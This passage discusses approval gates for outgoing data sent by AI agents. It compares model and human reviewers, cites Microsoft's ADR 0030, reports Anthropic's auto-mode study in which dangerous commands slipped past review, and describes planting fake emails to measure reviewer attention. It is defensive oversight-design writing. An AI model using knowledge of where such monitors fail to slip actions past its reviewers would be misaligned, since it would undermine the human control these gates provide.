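A company may also require a named employee to authorize and answer for the release of customer data, and a model can't take on that responsibility. Under Microsoft's ADR 0030, a model's answer doesn't count as human approval, however accurate the model is. Kodathala and colleagues tried to use a model's advice to satisfy the human approval step in Microsoft's software, and the software rejected it. A gate that uses both human and model reviewers should record which one approved each message.

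Anthropic's engineers write that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

For outgoing data, a sensible arrangement lets the model refuse messages but not release them. The model checks every held message and returns clear violations to the agent, which can correct them without taking up anyone's time. The manager decides on the rest and can overrule a mistaken refusal. A company could reasonably let the model release low-risk messages too, such as a status update with no attachment, if it accepts the occasional error.

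Adding a person after the model helps only if that person reads the preview. In Anthropic's study, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. A manager who sees two filtered requests a day might do much better than a tester facing dozens, but the study did not test that.

A company can test its own reviewers by adapting Anthropic's method. From time to time, the gate shows them a preview of a plainly wrong email, such as one with invented bank details, and never sends it, even if they approve it. The share they refuse directly measures their attention. These tests may also make people more careful. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90 per cent of those who noticed an attack after reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future, though the researchers did not check whether they were. If reviewers approve most of the planted emails,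 the company should ask them about fewer messages and rely more on rules that block messages.
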